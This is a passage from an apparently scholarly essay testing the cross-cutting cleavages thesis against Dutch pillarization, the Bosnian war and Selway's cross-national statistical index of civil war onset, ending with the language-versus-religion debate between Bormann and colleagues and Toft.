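For about half a century after 1917, much of Dutch life took place inside separate Catholic, Protestant, socialist and, more loosely, liberal blocs, which the Dutch called pillars. A Catholic child went to a Catholic school and could later join a Catholic trade union, read a Catholic newspaper, listen to the Catholic broadcaster and vote for the Catholic party. Religious leaders worked to keep the pillars separate. In 1954 the Catholic bishops forbade the faithful to join the socialist trade union federation or listen regularly to the socialist broadcaster, and threatened to refuse them the sacraments if they did.

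This was a rigid society by Coser's criteria. Memberships overlapped within each pillar but rarely between pillars, and they took up far more of a person's life than he thought safe. In *The Politics of Accommodation* (1967), the Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that the country stayed peaceful and stable because the leaders of the blocs cooperated with each other over the heads of their followers.

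The model for this cooperation was a package deal in 1917, in which the religious parties got state funding for religious schools on the same terms as public ones, and the socialists and many liberals got the vote for all men. Later leaders shared out subsidies and public posts roughly in proportion to the size of each pillar, negotiated in private, and avoided outvoting a pillar on matters its members held sacred. They could do this because their followers mostly deferred to them. On this account, the danger of a split helped to prevent one by giving leaders who could see it coming a reason to compromise. Thirty years later, Lijphart (1998) was still recommending such arrangements for divided countries in which "a spontaneous consensus is in short supply".

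The American political scientist Eric Nordlinger generalized the point in *Conflict Regulation in Divided Societies* (1972). He gave leaders the central role in containing conflict and rejected cross-cutting divisions as the explanation. But he asked how a society regulates a conflict that is already severe, which is a narrower question than Coser's. Cross-cutting ties might keep most quarrels from becoming severe, even if they do little to regulate a conflict that already is.

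Austria provides a rough comparison. Its Catholic conservatives and socialists lived in camps about as separate as the Dutch pillars, and they fought a brief civil war in 1934. After 1945 the camps were still separate, but their leaders governed together for two decades and the country stayed peaceful. A change in cross-cutting ties can't explain the shift from war to peace. Cooperation between leaders might, although Allied troops also occupied Austria until 1955 and the economy was growing quickly. Bargains among leaders can also fail, as Lebanon's did in 1975.

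Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, concluded that the theoretical objections to Lijphart's theory carried considerable weight. For the cross-cutting thesis, the main difficulty with the Dutch case is that the country may never have been close to violence. The pillars began to break down in the late 1960s, and the Dutch did not start fighting when the old leaders lost their influence. If there was never much danger, the Dutch peace is weak evidence that either leaders or ties prevent civil wars.

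### Class across religion

Defenders of the thesis can reply that class was a cross-cutting cleavage in the Netherlands. The Catholic and Protestant pillars each contained workers, farmers and employers. A Catholic miner shared an interest in wages with a socialist docker, and a church with his boss.

Goodin (1975), in *Cross-Cutting Cleavages and Social Conflict*, accepted that cross-cutting cleavages seem to moderate conflict. One of his two explanations does not depend on friendships between members of opposing groups. A party that wants to win has to appeal to voters who differ on many issues, so it must stay near the middle on most of them. In his example, a socialist party with both Protestant and Catholic supporters would lose some of them if it took an extreme position on religion.

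In the Netherlands, class cut across religion, but this moderated class conflict more than religious conflict. The religious parties drew voters from all classes, so they had to be moderate about wages and welfare. But the Catholic party had few Protestant voters to lose, so electoral competition gave it little reason to be moderate about religion.

It also matters whether people in the same class but different pillars had anything to do with each other. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 are Catholic and 30 are Protestant, and half of each group are workers. The remaining 30 are secular, with 15 workers in the socialist pillar and 15 middle-class people in the liberal one. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern is roughly the Dutch one.) Rae and Taylor's measure, which uses only people's group memberships, comes to 0.46. That is not far below the 0.51 of the evenly mixed town, so by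 this measure the society is thoroughly cross-cut. Yet the Catholic and socialist workers attend different union meetings and read different newspapers, so few of them have the relationships that would divide their loyalties and give them a personal reason to hold back in a quarrel between the pillars.

Shifting alliances fit the Dutch case much better. No pillar had a majority or could expect one. The Catholic party governed with Labour from 1946 to 1958, and from 1959 mostly with the Protestants and liberals. Any leader who humiliated another bloc might need its votes a few years later, which is the reason for restraint that Truman and Dahl had in mind. The leaders Lijphart described may have been prudent partly because the party system gave them this incentive.

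Even so, it is hard to credit class with keeping the peace. Four minorities that can't govern alone need partners even if they disagree only about religion. The 1917 deal required a second issue, but only because the parties cared about schools and suffrage to different degrees, and it did not require anyone to belong to both sides. The Dutch case is therefore fairly strong evidence against the idea that peace depends on personal ties across the main cleavage, but hardly any evidence against the idea that leaders hold back when they expect to need each other.

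### How mixed Bosnia was

Bosnia was one of the six republics of Yugoslavia, a communist federation. In the 1981 census, 39.5 per cent of its people were Muslims (an ethnic category as well as a religious one), 32 per cent were Serbs, who are mostly Orthodox, and 18.4 per cent were Croats, who are mostly Catholic. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and Bosnia followed in the spring of 1992. The Bosnian war lasted until late 1995 and killed about 100,000 people.

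Reporters covering the break-up of Yugoslavia wrote a good deal about mixed couples. Botev (1994), in *Where East Meets West*, found no clear upward trend in intermarriage in the country's marriage registrations from 1962 to 1989, although officials had long claimed that it was growing. Across Yugoslavia, between 12 and 13 per cent of marriages were mixed. In Bosnia, the figure was 11.4 per cent in 1962–64, 9.5 per cent in 1970–72, 12.2 per cent in 1980–82 and 11.9 per cent in 1987–89.

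That is low for such a mixed republic. If Bosnians had chosen spouses without regard to ethnicity or place, about two in three marriages would have been mixed, based on the census shares. Botev estimated how much more likely people were to marry within their group than under random matching, after allowing for group sizes and the greater ease of marrying into a similar culture. In Bosnia the estimate was about seven times for Muslims, eight for Serbs and seventeen for Croats. Serbs and Croats had a stronger tendency to marry within their own group there than in most other parts of Yugoslavia.

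The political scientist V. P. Gagnon objected to relying on averages for the whole country, or even for a republic. In *Reaction to the Special Issue of AEER*, a letter about an article by Botev and a co-author, he pointed out that people mostly marry someone who lives nearby, so the useful figures are those for mixed areas where fighting later broke out. In the Sarajevo region, 25 per cent of marriages were mixed. The news agency IPS reported that 30 per cent of newlyweds in central Sarajevo and in Mostar were in mixed marriages, and both cities became battlefields. In Croatia, about 30 per cent of the Serbs who married during the 1980s married Croats.

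Some of Gagnon's other numbers are less reliable. He argued that in Serbia without its two provinces, where 85 per cent of people were Serbs, at most 15 per cent of marriages could be mixed, so the actual 9.8 per cent was two thirds of the maximum. But 100 people form only 50 marriages. If 15 of those people are not Serbs and all 15 marry Serbs, 15 of the 50 marriages are mixed, or 30 per cent. The actual rate was therefore about a third of the maximum, and his figure for Croatia needs the same correction. He also guessed, from the figures for Croatia as a whole, that almost half of the Serbs marrying in Slavonia, the mixed part of Croatia with the worst fighting, took Croat spouses.

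His main point still holds after the corrections. Marriage across ethnic lines was uncommon in most of Bosnia but fairly common in its cities, and there was fighting in both.

Marriage was also only one kind of tie, and a demanding one. In 1990 a survey asked 4,232 Yugoslavs about relations between nationalities where they lived and worked. In neighbourhoods, 57 per cent called relations good, 28 per cent satisfactory and 12 per cent bad or very bad. In workplaces, 36 per cent called them good, 28 per cent satisfactory and 6 per cent bad or very bad. In 1998 the sociologist Anthony Oberschall, who reported these results, also interviewed former managers of a metal factory, a construction company, several schools and other large workplaces. None remembered a hostile incident between nationalities before the war reached them. The managers may have remembered the years before the war too fondly,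 but the survey was taken before the fighting began.

### From neighbours to enemies

Oberschall (2000), in *The manipulation of ethnicity*, tried to explain how people who reported such good relations came to support, or at least tolerate, the killing of their neighbours. He proposed that Yugoslavs had two "frames", or ways of understanding ethnic relations. In the normal frame, people saw each other as neighbours, and some did not know or care what nationality their neighbours were. The crisis frame came from family memories of the two world wars and the Balkan wars, in which armies and militias had massacred civilians and held everyone responsible for what others of their nationality had done. This frame lay dormant under communist rule.

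Serb intellectuals revived it in the 1980s over Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia. Newspapers reported that Albanians were raping Serb women, although Serb social scientists found that the rate of rape was lower in Kosovo than in central Serbia and that most rapes in Kosovo did not cross ethnic lines. Slobodan Milošević used the issue to take control of the Serbian communist party and the state broadcaster. Croatian television developed its own version, and stations in Belgrade and Zagreb sometimes claimed the same corpses as victims from their own side.

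Cross-cutting ties should have made people doubt these stories. People normally check what they hear on the news against what their friends say, and a Serb with Muslim friends had good evidence that the stories were false. But Oberschall's informants told him that friends of different nationalities either stopped discussing politics to remain friends or stopped being friends. They then talked about politics with people of their own nationality, who were likely to agree with them. So even a friendship that survived could stop correcting false beliefs. One Serb couple had fled their village because the radio reported a Muslim plan to kill the men and put the women in harems. When a journalist asked whether the village's Muslims had ever harmed them, the couple said no, their Muslim neighbors had always been decent people.

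The elections of 1990 gave nationalists a second opening. Their parties told voters that the other nationalities would vote as blocs, so splitting their own vote would be foolish. Each group then had reason to vote as a bloc because it expected the others to. Even so, the winners did not have overwhelming support. The main Croatian nationalist party won 41.5 per cent of the vote in Croatia and 58 per cent of the seats.

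Oberschall followed what happened next in Prijedor, a district in north-western Bosnia where Muslims were 44 per cent of the population and Serbs 42.5 per cent. Serbs held most of the leading posts, and nobody had complained of mistreatment. In the local assembly, the main Muslim party won 30 seats, the Serb nationalist party 28 and other parties 32. The Serb nationalists set up a parallel government and secretly armed a force with weapons from Serbia and the Yugoslav army. On the night of 29 April 1992, 1,775 armed Serbs seized the town without firing a shot. Expulsions and massacres followed, and the new authorities held non-Serbs at the Omarska camp, where guards tortured and killed many of them.

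In 14 of the 17 attacks on Prijedor villages that Oberschall examined, the survivors recognized none of the attackers, even though the attackers wore no masks. This supports Gagnon's view that outsiders brought the violence in. Strangers did much of the killing, but they had local help. The guards at the Omarska camp came from nearby villages, and the interrogators were Prijedor police inspectors.

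They also did not need most local Serbs to agree with them. A Serb lawyer in nearby Banja Luka guessed that 30 per cent of Serbs there opposed ethnic cleansing and that 60 per cent supported it or were confused, and went along with the 10 per cent who had the guns and the television tower. A United Nations commission put Serb paramilitaries in Bosnia at 20,000 to 40,000 men. Oberschall takes this to be 10 to 20 per cent of Serb men of military age, although he gives the number of such men as 700,000, which would make it 3 to 6 per cent. (His 700,000 looks too high, since it is about the number of Bosnian Serb males of all ages.)

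Oberschall's evidence for the part that leaders played is strong, because the propaganda, the weapons and the coups all left records. The idea of a frame explains less than it seems to. It attributes neighbourly behaviour to the normal frame and people turning on each other to the crisis frame, so it is hard to see what behaviour would count against it. But the idea does help explain why the propaganda worked so quickly. Leaders made nationality override everything else by drawing on fears that many families already had, and they might have failed in a country without a massacre in living memory.

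### Cleavages that came to coincide

A defender of the thesis can argue that Bosnia never had the structure Coser described. Religion and nationality divided people along almost the same lines, and marriages across those lines were rarer than visitors to Sarajevo supposed. After the 1990 elections, party divisions also followed nationality. Across Yugoslavia, wealth and territory added to the split. By 1988, output per head was twice the Yugoslav average in Slovenia, 65 per cent of it in Bosnia and 24 per cent in Kosovo.

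Alliances among political leaders had also stopped shifting. Serbia's two provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, had their own seats in federal bodies and usually voted against Serbia. After Milošević abolished their autonomy and put loyalists in charge of Vojvodina and Montenegro, he controlled their votes. Slovene and Croat leaders could no longer hope to find partners on the next issue and turned to nationalism of their own. This is the strongest part of the defence, because the change came before the wars and the mechanism predicts what followed.

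Comparisons between groups also seem to support the defence, except in the case of Croats. In the 1981 census, roughly 15 per cent of married Montenegrins and 8 per cent of married Hungarians had a Serb spouse, and neither group fought the Serbs in the 1990s. The figure was about 1 per cent for Muslims and 0.4 per cent for Albanians, who both fought them. Only about 4 per cent of Croats had a Serb spouse in the country as a whole, but after adjusting for group size, Croats were about twice as inclined as Hungarians or Macedonians to marry Serbs. Yet Croats and Serbs went to war in 1991, while Macedonia left the federation peacefully. The likelier explanation is political. Few Serbs lived in Macedonia, but many lived in Croatia and Bosnia, and nationalist leaders disputed who should rule the land they lived on.

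Vojvodina is the favourite example of the thesis's defenders. The share of mixed marriages there rose from 22.5 per cent in the early 1960s to 28.4 per cent in the late 1980s, and the province escaped the fighting. Botev thought intermarriage might have helped, but he also found that Vojvodina's peoples were mostly no keener to marry out than they were elsewhere. They intermarried more because the province had many small groups, whose members had few potential partners within their own group. The marriages were still useful as ties, and if anything they are better evidence for the thesis because peaceful attitudes did not produce them. But Belgrade also firmly controlled Vojvodina, so there was no contest over which state it belonged to. Even so, according to *The Memory of Young People From Vojvodina Born in Mixed Marriages*, nationalist propaganda harmed the province's minorities, and many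 of their members left the country.

Another defence of Coser's thesis rests on his condition that a society must tolerate conflict. He expected suppressed grievances to break out along one major line, and Yugoslavia's rulers suppressed nationalist complaints for decades. On this reading, ties between neighbours could not protect a society that had no safe way to argue about nationality. But the 1990 elections let people argue about it in public and made matters worse.

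### Whether the ties failed or somebody broke them first

Intermarriage rates held steady until at least 1989, and most people still described relations with neighbours of other nationalities as good or satisfactory in 1990. So, as with the Nuer and the Dinka, the ties were in place when leaders began to mobilize against the other side. Milošević's supporters were holding mass rallies by the summer of 1988, about three years before the war in Croatia and nearly four before the one in Bosnia. Many of the ties seem to have broken only towards the end of that period. One refugee recalled that her neighbours began to avoid her family only a few months before the war.

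Some cross-cutting ties did produce resistance. In the 1990 issues of *Oslobođenje*, the Sarajevo newspaper, Oberschall's students found repeated protests against ethnic hatred from town councils, trade unions, youth associations and veterans' groups, the kinds of organization the thesis relies on. In Mostar, a youth association and a trade union jointly condemned the spread of nationalist hatred. But many of these bodies belonged to the communist order and had little to offer voters once it was collapsing.

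Go-betweens appeared too, but extremists attacked them. Josip Reihl-Kir, a Croat police chief in Slavonia, negotiated ceasefires between Serbs and Croats until an extremist from the ruling Croatian party shot him. In Osijek, a bomb destroyed the house of a Serb economist who sat in the Croatian parliament as an independent moderate, and the mayor refused her police protection. A former student told her that it had been dangerous to be seen talking to her. Among the Tonga, people with ties to both sides could press for a settlement because nobody would kill them for it, but in Croatia and Bosnia such people had lost that safety before the worst of the fighting began.

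Divided loyalty seems to have made people reluctant to fight without making them refuse. Oberschall retells the story of a Serb who had Muslim and Croat friends and resisted his local party for weeks before he took a gun. He did not think his friends could protect him from extremists, and he feared that Serbs would call him a traitor. A Serb taxi driver said that his own side would kill him if he didn't fight, and that other Muslims would kill his Muslim friends if they didn't. Many Serbs evaded the draft, but neither the survey nor the interviews show whether those with Muslim or Croat relatives did so more often than those without. That comparison would be the best test of whether ties restrained anyone. If ties did restrain people, the thesis could be right about individuals and still fail to predict the war, because a few tens of thousands of armed men could start it without the rest.

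## Selway's cross-national tests of civil war onset

Comparing how likely civil war is in different kinds of society requires a measure of how far each country's cleavages cross and a list of its civil wars, not just single cases like Bosnia and the Netherlands. Joel Selway, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, built such a measure from opinion surveys and used it to study civil war onset. Onset is the start of armed conflict between a state and an organized group within it, with deaths above a set number.

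### Why counting ethnic groups can't test the thesis

Researchers who ask whether diversity leads to war have usually measured diversity by ethnic fractionalization, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of the population. A country with two equal groups scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and one with ten equal groups scores 0.9.

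In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and Laitin found that greater ethnic or religious diversity did not by itself make a country more prone to civil war, contrary to what many journalists and policymakers had assumed.

Social divisions could still matter despite this result, because fractionalization doesn't measure the feature Coser cared about, which is whether the divisions cut across each other. In one of the two towns of 100 people described earlier, each ethnic group has its own religion. In the other, the religions are spread evenly across both groups. Both towns score 0.5 on ethnicity and 0.5 on religion, so a researcher who puts both numbers into a statistical model can't tell the towns apart, even though the first should be much more dangerous if Coser is right. If diverse countries include some of each kind, the two could average out to the result that Fearon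 and Laitin found.

Treating each combination of ethnicity and religion as a separate group makes the problem worse. The divided town then has two groups and scores 0.5, while the mixed town has four and scores 0.75, so the mixed town appears more dangerous. If everyone in one of the divided town's ethnic groups converted to the other group's religion, the town would still score 0.5, even though everyone would now share a religion.

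In a related criticism, Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) argued in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* that fractionalization and the usual measure of income inequality between individuals both fail to capture the political exclusion and economic inequality that drive people to rebel.

### How the index works

In *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, Selway (2011) defined two cleavages as perfectly cross-cutting when they are statistically independent. For example, ethnicity and religion cross perfectly if knowing a person's ethnic group does not help predict their religion. His index measures how close a society comes to this independence.

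Suppose 1,000 people belong to two ethnic groups, Blue and Green, and two religions, Alpha and Beta.

| | Alpha | Beta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Green | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If ethnicity and religion were independent, half of the Blues and half of the Greens would be Alphas, so each of the four inner cells would have 250 people. Each actual cell differs from this by 150. The chi-square statistic adds up these differences after squaring each one and dividing it by the expected number:

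χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 4 × (150² / 250) = 360

Chi-square grows with the number of people and the number of groups, so on its own it can't compare countries. Cramér's V corrects for this by dividing chi-square by the largest value it could have. That maximum is n × m, where n is the number of people and m is one less than the number of groups on whichever cleavage has fewer. With two groups on each side, m is 1, and so

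V = √(χ² / (n × m)) = √(360 / 1,000) = 0.6

Both cleavages split this society evenly, so V equals the difference between the share of Blues who are Alphas (80 per cent) and the share of Greens who are (20 per cent), or 0.6. V is high when the cleavages reinforce each other, so Selway subtracts it from 1 to get an index of cross-cutting, which is 0.4 here.

Rae and Taylor's 1970 measure gives 0.32 for the same society. Of all possible pairs of people, 16 per cent share an ethnic group but not a religion, and another 16 per cent share a religion but not an ethnic group. This score can't be compared directly with the 0.4 from Selway's index because the two measures have different maximums. With two ethnic groups of equal size, Rae and Taylor's measure can't rise above about 0.5 in a large society, so 0.32 is nearly two thirds of the maximum, while 0.4 is less than half of the maximum on Selway's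 index.

The older measure also depends on the number and size of the groups. Selway's index is 1 for any society in which the cleavages are independent, whereas Rae and Taylor's measure is 0.5 if each cleavage has two equal groups and 0.44 if each has three. In his example of two ethnic groups spread evenly over three religions, Selway reports 0.33 for the older measure, but the formula he gives for it yields 0.5. Across real countries, the two measures are only loosely related.

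### How a few people can change the score

Selway works through an example with real data from a 1996 Swiss survey, which asked 1,088 people about their religion and the language they spoke at home. More German speakers were Protestant (297) than Catholic (209), while more French speakers were Catholic (200) than Protestant (135). All but three of the 188 Italian speakers were Catholic. With five language categories and seven religious ones, chi-square is 381.2 and the index is 0.70, close to the world average of 0.72.

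Seven people whose home language was classed as "other" account for 44 per cent of that chi-square. One is Hindu, three are Muslim and three are Orthodox Christian. If language and religion were independent, the expected count in each of those three cells would be a small fraction of one, so even one or three people add a lot to the chi-square. Keeping only the three main languages and the two main churches leaves 1,027 people and lowers the index to 0.57. Switzerland then appears less cross-cut than the average country in Eastern Europe, the region with the lowest scores.

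The distortion can also go the other way, and it can be extreme. In a society of 1,000 people where ethnicity and religion cross perfectly, adding one person who is the only member of her ethnic group and the only follower of her religion lowers the index from 1 to 0.29. Rae and Taylor's measure hardly changes, because one person has little effect on the share of pairs.

Selway kept every category that appeared in a survey, even if only one person belonged to it. He averaged the scores of countries with several surveys, which reduces the resulting error, and published the underlying tables so that others could group people differently. Random errors in a measure usually hide a real relationship, so his findings may understate the effect of cross-cutting. But with only about 100 countries, inaccurate scores for a few could also create a false relationship.

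Like Rae and Taylor's measure, the index ignores how salient the divisions are and whether people on different sides ever meet. Selway wrote that measuring how far ethnicity and religion cross may not be meaningful in Malaysia, where they seem almost inseparable. Latin America has the highest average score for ethnicity and religion, 0.90, because nearly everyone there shares a Catholic identity. A common religion might divide the loyalties of people in an ethnic quarrel, but if there are no religious disputes, they can't draw energy away from ethnic ones or give ethnic groups allies. A shared church did not prevent long civil wars in Guatemala and Peru, in which most of the dead were indigenous.

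### Ethnicity, religion and the start of civil wars

Selway's *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2011) used the index to test whether countries were less likely to have a civil war when religion cut across ethnicity. He took data on people's ethnicity and religion from large public opinion surveys, including the Afrobarometer, the Eurobarometer and their Latin American and Asian counterparts, and from some World Health Organization studies of ageing. His list of wars came from researchers in Uppsala and Oslo and was restricted to conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

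Selway controlled for other influences on the risk of war using a set of variables from Fearon and Laitin. These included income, oil, democracy and whether a country had a sizeable territory cut off from the capital by another country or by 100 kilometres of water. He also allowed for the tendency of wars to recur. In one version, he assumed that the extra risk left by a previous war halves about every three years, and the main results barely changed.

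In Selway's models, no measure of a single cleavage predicted civil war, and neither did various pairs of these measures. Cross-cuttingness between ethnicity and religion was a statistically significant predictor when he included an interaction that let its effect depend on ethnic fractionalization.

An interaction between ethnic diversity and cross-cutting religion makes sense because a country needs ethnic divisions before religion can cut across them. Whether each ethnic group has its own religion could matter a great deal in a country with many groups, but it should hardly matter where almost everyone belongs to one. The thesis implies that ethnic diversity should be dangerous where religion reinforces it and much less so where religion cuts across it.

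Selway's work on economic growth in 96 countries, which used the same kind of model, illustrates such an effect in numbers. He estimated that a completely fractionalized country grew more slowly than one with a single ethnic group by 7.54 percentage points a year, minus 7.92 times the index for language and religion. The gap is about 5 points at Myanmar's score of 0.32, about 1.5 points at the sample average of 0.76, and about zero at 0.95. These estimates are rough, and the interaction term was not statistically significant.

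The war result concerns how cross-cutting and ethnic diversity interact, so it depends mostly on the diverse countries in the sample. It does not show that cross-cut countries in general have fewer civil wars, but it offers a plausible explanation of Fearon and Laitin's result.

### Why rebels might find it hard to recruit

In *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, Gubler and Selway (2012) added class and region to religion and proposed why cross-cutting should matter. They argued that rebel leaders face three obstacles to recruiting in a society where ethnicity does not line up with other divisions.

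When an ethnic group is divided by class, region and religion, fewer of its members will identify with its nationalist goals. If some members are rich and others poor, and they live all over the country, an independent state would be worth very different amounts to them. Leaders will also have less social control over members, because it is easier to shame or punish people who won't help if they live in the same valley and attend the same church. Communication within the group will be worse too, so leaders will find it harder to spread their message and coordinate their followers.

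The obstacle about goals resembles Coser's divided loyalty, but the other two don't require anyone to feel sympathy for the other side. A Blue who lives among Greens might dislike all of them and still be out of reach of the Blue rebels. If these two obstacles account for most of the effect, cross-cutting keeps the peace by making groups hard to organize, whether or not relations between them are friendly.

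The argument applies best to rebels who have to recruit an army from ordinary people, and less well to Prijedor, where the Serb nationalists needed few men and got their weapons from outside.

Using data from over 100 countries, Gubler and Selway found that civil war onset was on average "nearly twelve times less probable" where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity. This is a very large effect, but its meaning depends heavily on which levels of cross-cuttingness are being compared, and their abstract does not give them.

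For example, suppose that the risk of civil war onset were twelve times as high at the bottom of the index as at the top, and changed by a constant proportion in between. Sub-Saharan Africa averages 0.80 for ethnicity and religion, and Eastern Europe averages 0.61. A country that moved from 0.61 to 0.80 would cut its risk by a bit more than a third, which is useful but much less than a twelvefold reduction. Few countries could move from reinforcing to cross-cutting on three cleavages at once.

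The underlying risk is also low in most countries. Selway counted 99 onsets of civil or ethnic war between 1946 and 2008, or roughly one a year for every 100 countries. If a country with reinforcing cleavages had a risk of 2.4 per cent a year, a twelvefold reduction would lower it to 0.2 per cent. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one war would fall from about 38 per cent to 4 per cent, so even at the higher risk most countries would avoid war.

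Selway's later study, *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2017), covered 102 countries and used three lists of wars. Civil war was associated with income gaps between ethnic groups, most strongly where the groups also lived in separate regions and followed different religions. This fits the thesis well, since the risk was greatest where several cleavages coincided. But Selway also wrote that researchers still needed to test the specific mechanisms behind such findings, and that applies to the three obstacles to recruitment.

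### Surveys that came after the wars

These studies cover civil wars since 1946, but most of the surveys used for the index date from the 1980s or later. For many countries, the index therefore describes society after a war that may have changed it.

The danger is greatest for region, because wars drive people out of mixed areas. An ethnic group that once lived all over a country may end up concentrated in one part of it. In Bosnia, any national survey since independence records a population that the war has sorted. Such a country would have a low score for ethnicity and region and would have had a civil war, as the thesis predicts, even if its population had been thoroughly mixed beforehand.

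Ethnicity and religion are harder to change, which makes Selway's own study less vulnerable than his study with Gubler. He found that the scores changed little in most countries that had surveys from different years. This is evidence that the scores are stable over the period the surveys cover, but it is weaker evidence for wars that ended before the first survey and for countries too violent to survey repeatedly.

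Older conflicts may have shaped religious patterns too. Coşgel, Miceli and Yıldırım (2023), in *Religion, Rulers, and Conflict*, compiled annual data on religion and politics since the year 1000. They concluded that religion affects today's conflicts through a history of religious fragmentation and rulers who favoured people of their own faith, and that present-day religious fractionalization and polarization do not explain them. Centuries of hostility may therefore have produced both the reinforcing pattern found in a modern survey and the wars.

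Conflict sometimes leaves a society looking more cross-cut than before. Greece and Turkey exchanged most of their religious minorities in 1923, after a war between them. Most people left in Turkey, both Turks and Kurds, were Muslims, so religion cut across the main remaining ethnic division. This pattern, which the expulsions had produced, did not prevent a long war between the Turkish state and Kurdish rebels that began in 1984. So errors of this kind don't all favour the thesis. Many countries have no pre-war survey or census that could be used to correct them.

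### Missing countries and few wars

War also keeps survey researchers away. Selway had data for 124 of the 168 countries with more than 400,000 people. He covered about 60 per cent of the countries that had a civil or ethnic war between 1946 and 2008 (37 of 61), compared with about 80 per cent of the others. The missing countries were also poorer, with an average income per head of about $6,500, compared with $12,100 for those he covered.

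Missing war-torn countries would bias the results against the thesis if most of them had reinforcing cleavages, and in its favor if most were cross-cut. The second possibility is plausible because coverage was thinnest in sub-Saharan Africa, with 20 of 46 countries, and the African countries Selway covered mostly had high cross-cutting scores for ethnicity and religion, since either Christianity or Islam tends to dominate across ethnic lines. If the missing African countries resemble them, the data leave out a number of cross-cut societies that had civil wars anyway.

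The small number of wars is also a problem. Selway's data included 70 of the 99 onsets. Researchers usually record each country once per year, which yields thousands of rows, but a country's score is the same in every row. The studies therefore have about 100 independent cases, one per country, and fewer than 40 of those countries went to war.

Thirty-seven countries with wars may be enough to detect the effect of one cleavage, but Gubler and Selway looked at three together. If each cleavage is either reinforcing or cross-cutting, there are eight possible kinds of society, with an average of fewer than five of the 37 countries in each. With so few cases, one more war can greatly change the ratio between two kinds. If one kind had twelve wars and another of the same size had one, a second war in the latter would halve the ratio from twelve to six.

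Selway could also have run the tests in many ways, because his data set has nine cross-cutting indices for different pairs of cleavages. In his work on growth, the index for language and religion had a significant positive effect, but none of the other four he tried was significant, and three had the opposite sign. There are good theoretical reasons for the war study's focus on ethnicity and religion, but a result is more convincing if researchers choose the index before they see the data, or if the result also holds in countries that the original study left out.

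### Which conflicts count as civil wars

Researchers disagree about what counts as a civil war, which affects their results. Fearon and Laitin counted civil wars in 73 states and Selway counted them in 61, although the period Fearon and Laitin studied ended nine years earlier. Selway repeated his analysis with several other lists of wars.

Fearon and Laitin had found that poor countries and oil exporters were more prone to civil war, but neither result held up reliably in these checks of Selway's models. One possible reason is that many poor, war-torn countries were missing from his data. In his 2017 review, Selway nonetheless described the link between poverty and civil war as consistent across nearly all past studies. If one of the best-established findings in the field can weaken when the sample or the list changes, newer findings deserve some caution.

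The death threshold also excludes small, brief rebellions. One that begins with a few dozen fighters and collapses within a month never reaches 1,000 battle deaths, so it doesn't count as an onset. Gubler and Selway's argument is about recruitment, which affects how large a rebellion grows as much as whether anyone starts one. Their result could mean that cross-cut societies have as many would-be rebels as other societies, but that fewer of them raise an army. This would fit Moscona and colleagues' finding that social structure in Africa affected how long conflicts lasted much more than whether new ones began.

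### When the national score hides the groups that fight

Selway's review also reports findings against the thesis, though they concern communal violence, in which the state is not one of the two sides. In a later study of Indonesian districts from 1997 to 2014, Gubler, Selway and Ashutosh Varshney found less violence between Muslims and Christians where income gaps between groups were larger, and more where income cut across group lines. In another analysis, Selway and Gubler found that larger gaps were associated with more riots in countries with many ethnic groups, but with fewer in countries dominated by one. Selway suggested that rioters need less organization than rebels, so theories about rebel recruitment may not apply to them. That is reasonable, but it means Gubler and Selway's result may not extend to other kinds of violence, even if it is right about civil war.

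A national score also cannot show whether the group that rebelled was one with few cross-cutting ties, and better surveys would not change that. In a country with twenty ethnic groups, nineteen might mix freely across religions, regions and classes while one has its own religion and its own region. If a civil war broke out, the thesis predicts that the isolated group would be the one to rebel, and a rebellion by one of the nineteen would count against it. The country's score and its record of wars would be the same in both cases. Selway accepted that a measure for each group is better when a country's score comes mainly from groups that never took up arms.

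## Civil war studies by ethnic group, rank and values

Some researchers avoid the problem with national scores by studying ethnic groups one at a time. They compare each group with the one in power and record whether it rebels, so an isolated people in an otherwise mixed country is a separate case. Other researchers continue to compare countries, but look at how closely ethnicity lines up with class or people's values.

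### Language and religion

In the 1990s Samuel Huntington predicted that wars would increasingly follow religious lines, and much of the later research looked at religion without comparing it to anything else. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2017) compared religion with language, using data on ethnic groups from 1946 to 2009. They defend that comparison in *Getting Religion Wrong* (2024).

The data include up to three languages and three religions for each group. The Yoruba of Nigeria, for example, share a language but follow different religions. For each year, the researchers compared every group with the most powerful group in the country, or with the largest one in government if several shared power. They estimated how differences in language and religion affected the chance of armed conflict between a group and the state, counting conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths.

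They measured difference in four ways. Suppose everyone in the ruling group speaks one language, while 60 per cent of another group speak a second language and the rest speak the rulers' language. The first measure would score the linguistic difference as 0.6, and the second would count the groups as different because more than half of the people differ. The third sorted pairs of groups by whether they differ only in language, only in religion, or in both. The fourth counted pairs that differ in both as religious pairs, which should favour the view that religion is the greater danger.

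Linguistic difference was associated with more conflict in all four versions. It was a stronger predictor than religious difference in the first two, but the difference between the predictors was not statistically significant in the other two. Sustainable Security's *Language, Religion, and Ethnic Civil Wars* (2016), a summary by the same researchers, adds that the result held after 1990 and that religion was not the stronger predictor in any region. The gap was clearest in Eastern Europe and Asia. Even in the Middle East, language was a slightly stronger predictor, partly because of repeated Kurdish rebellions, though that estimate is uncertain.

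Bormann and colleagues attribute the importance of language to the rise of nationalism. Once states ran mass schooling and people needed the official language to get a job, speakers of other languages had a new grievance and newspapers in which their leaders could express it. The point about newspapers resembles Gubler and Selway's point about communication, since a common language makes a group easier to organize whatever its members believe.

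### Toft's objections

The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft challenged these findings in *Getting Religion Right in Civil Wars* (2021). She argued that a threshold of 25 deaths includes too many minor conflicts. When she reran the models on wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the results for language were much weaker.

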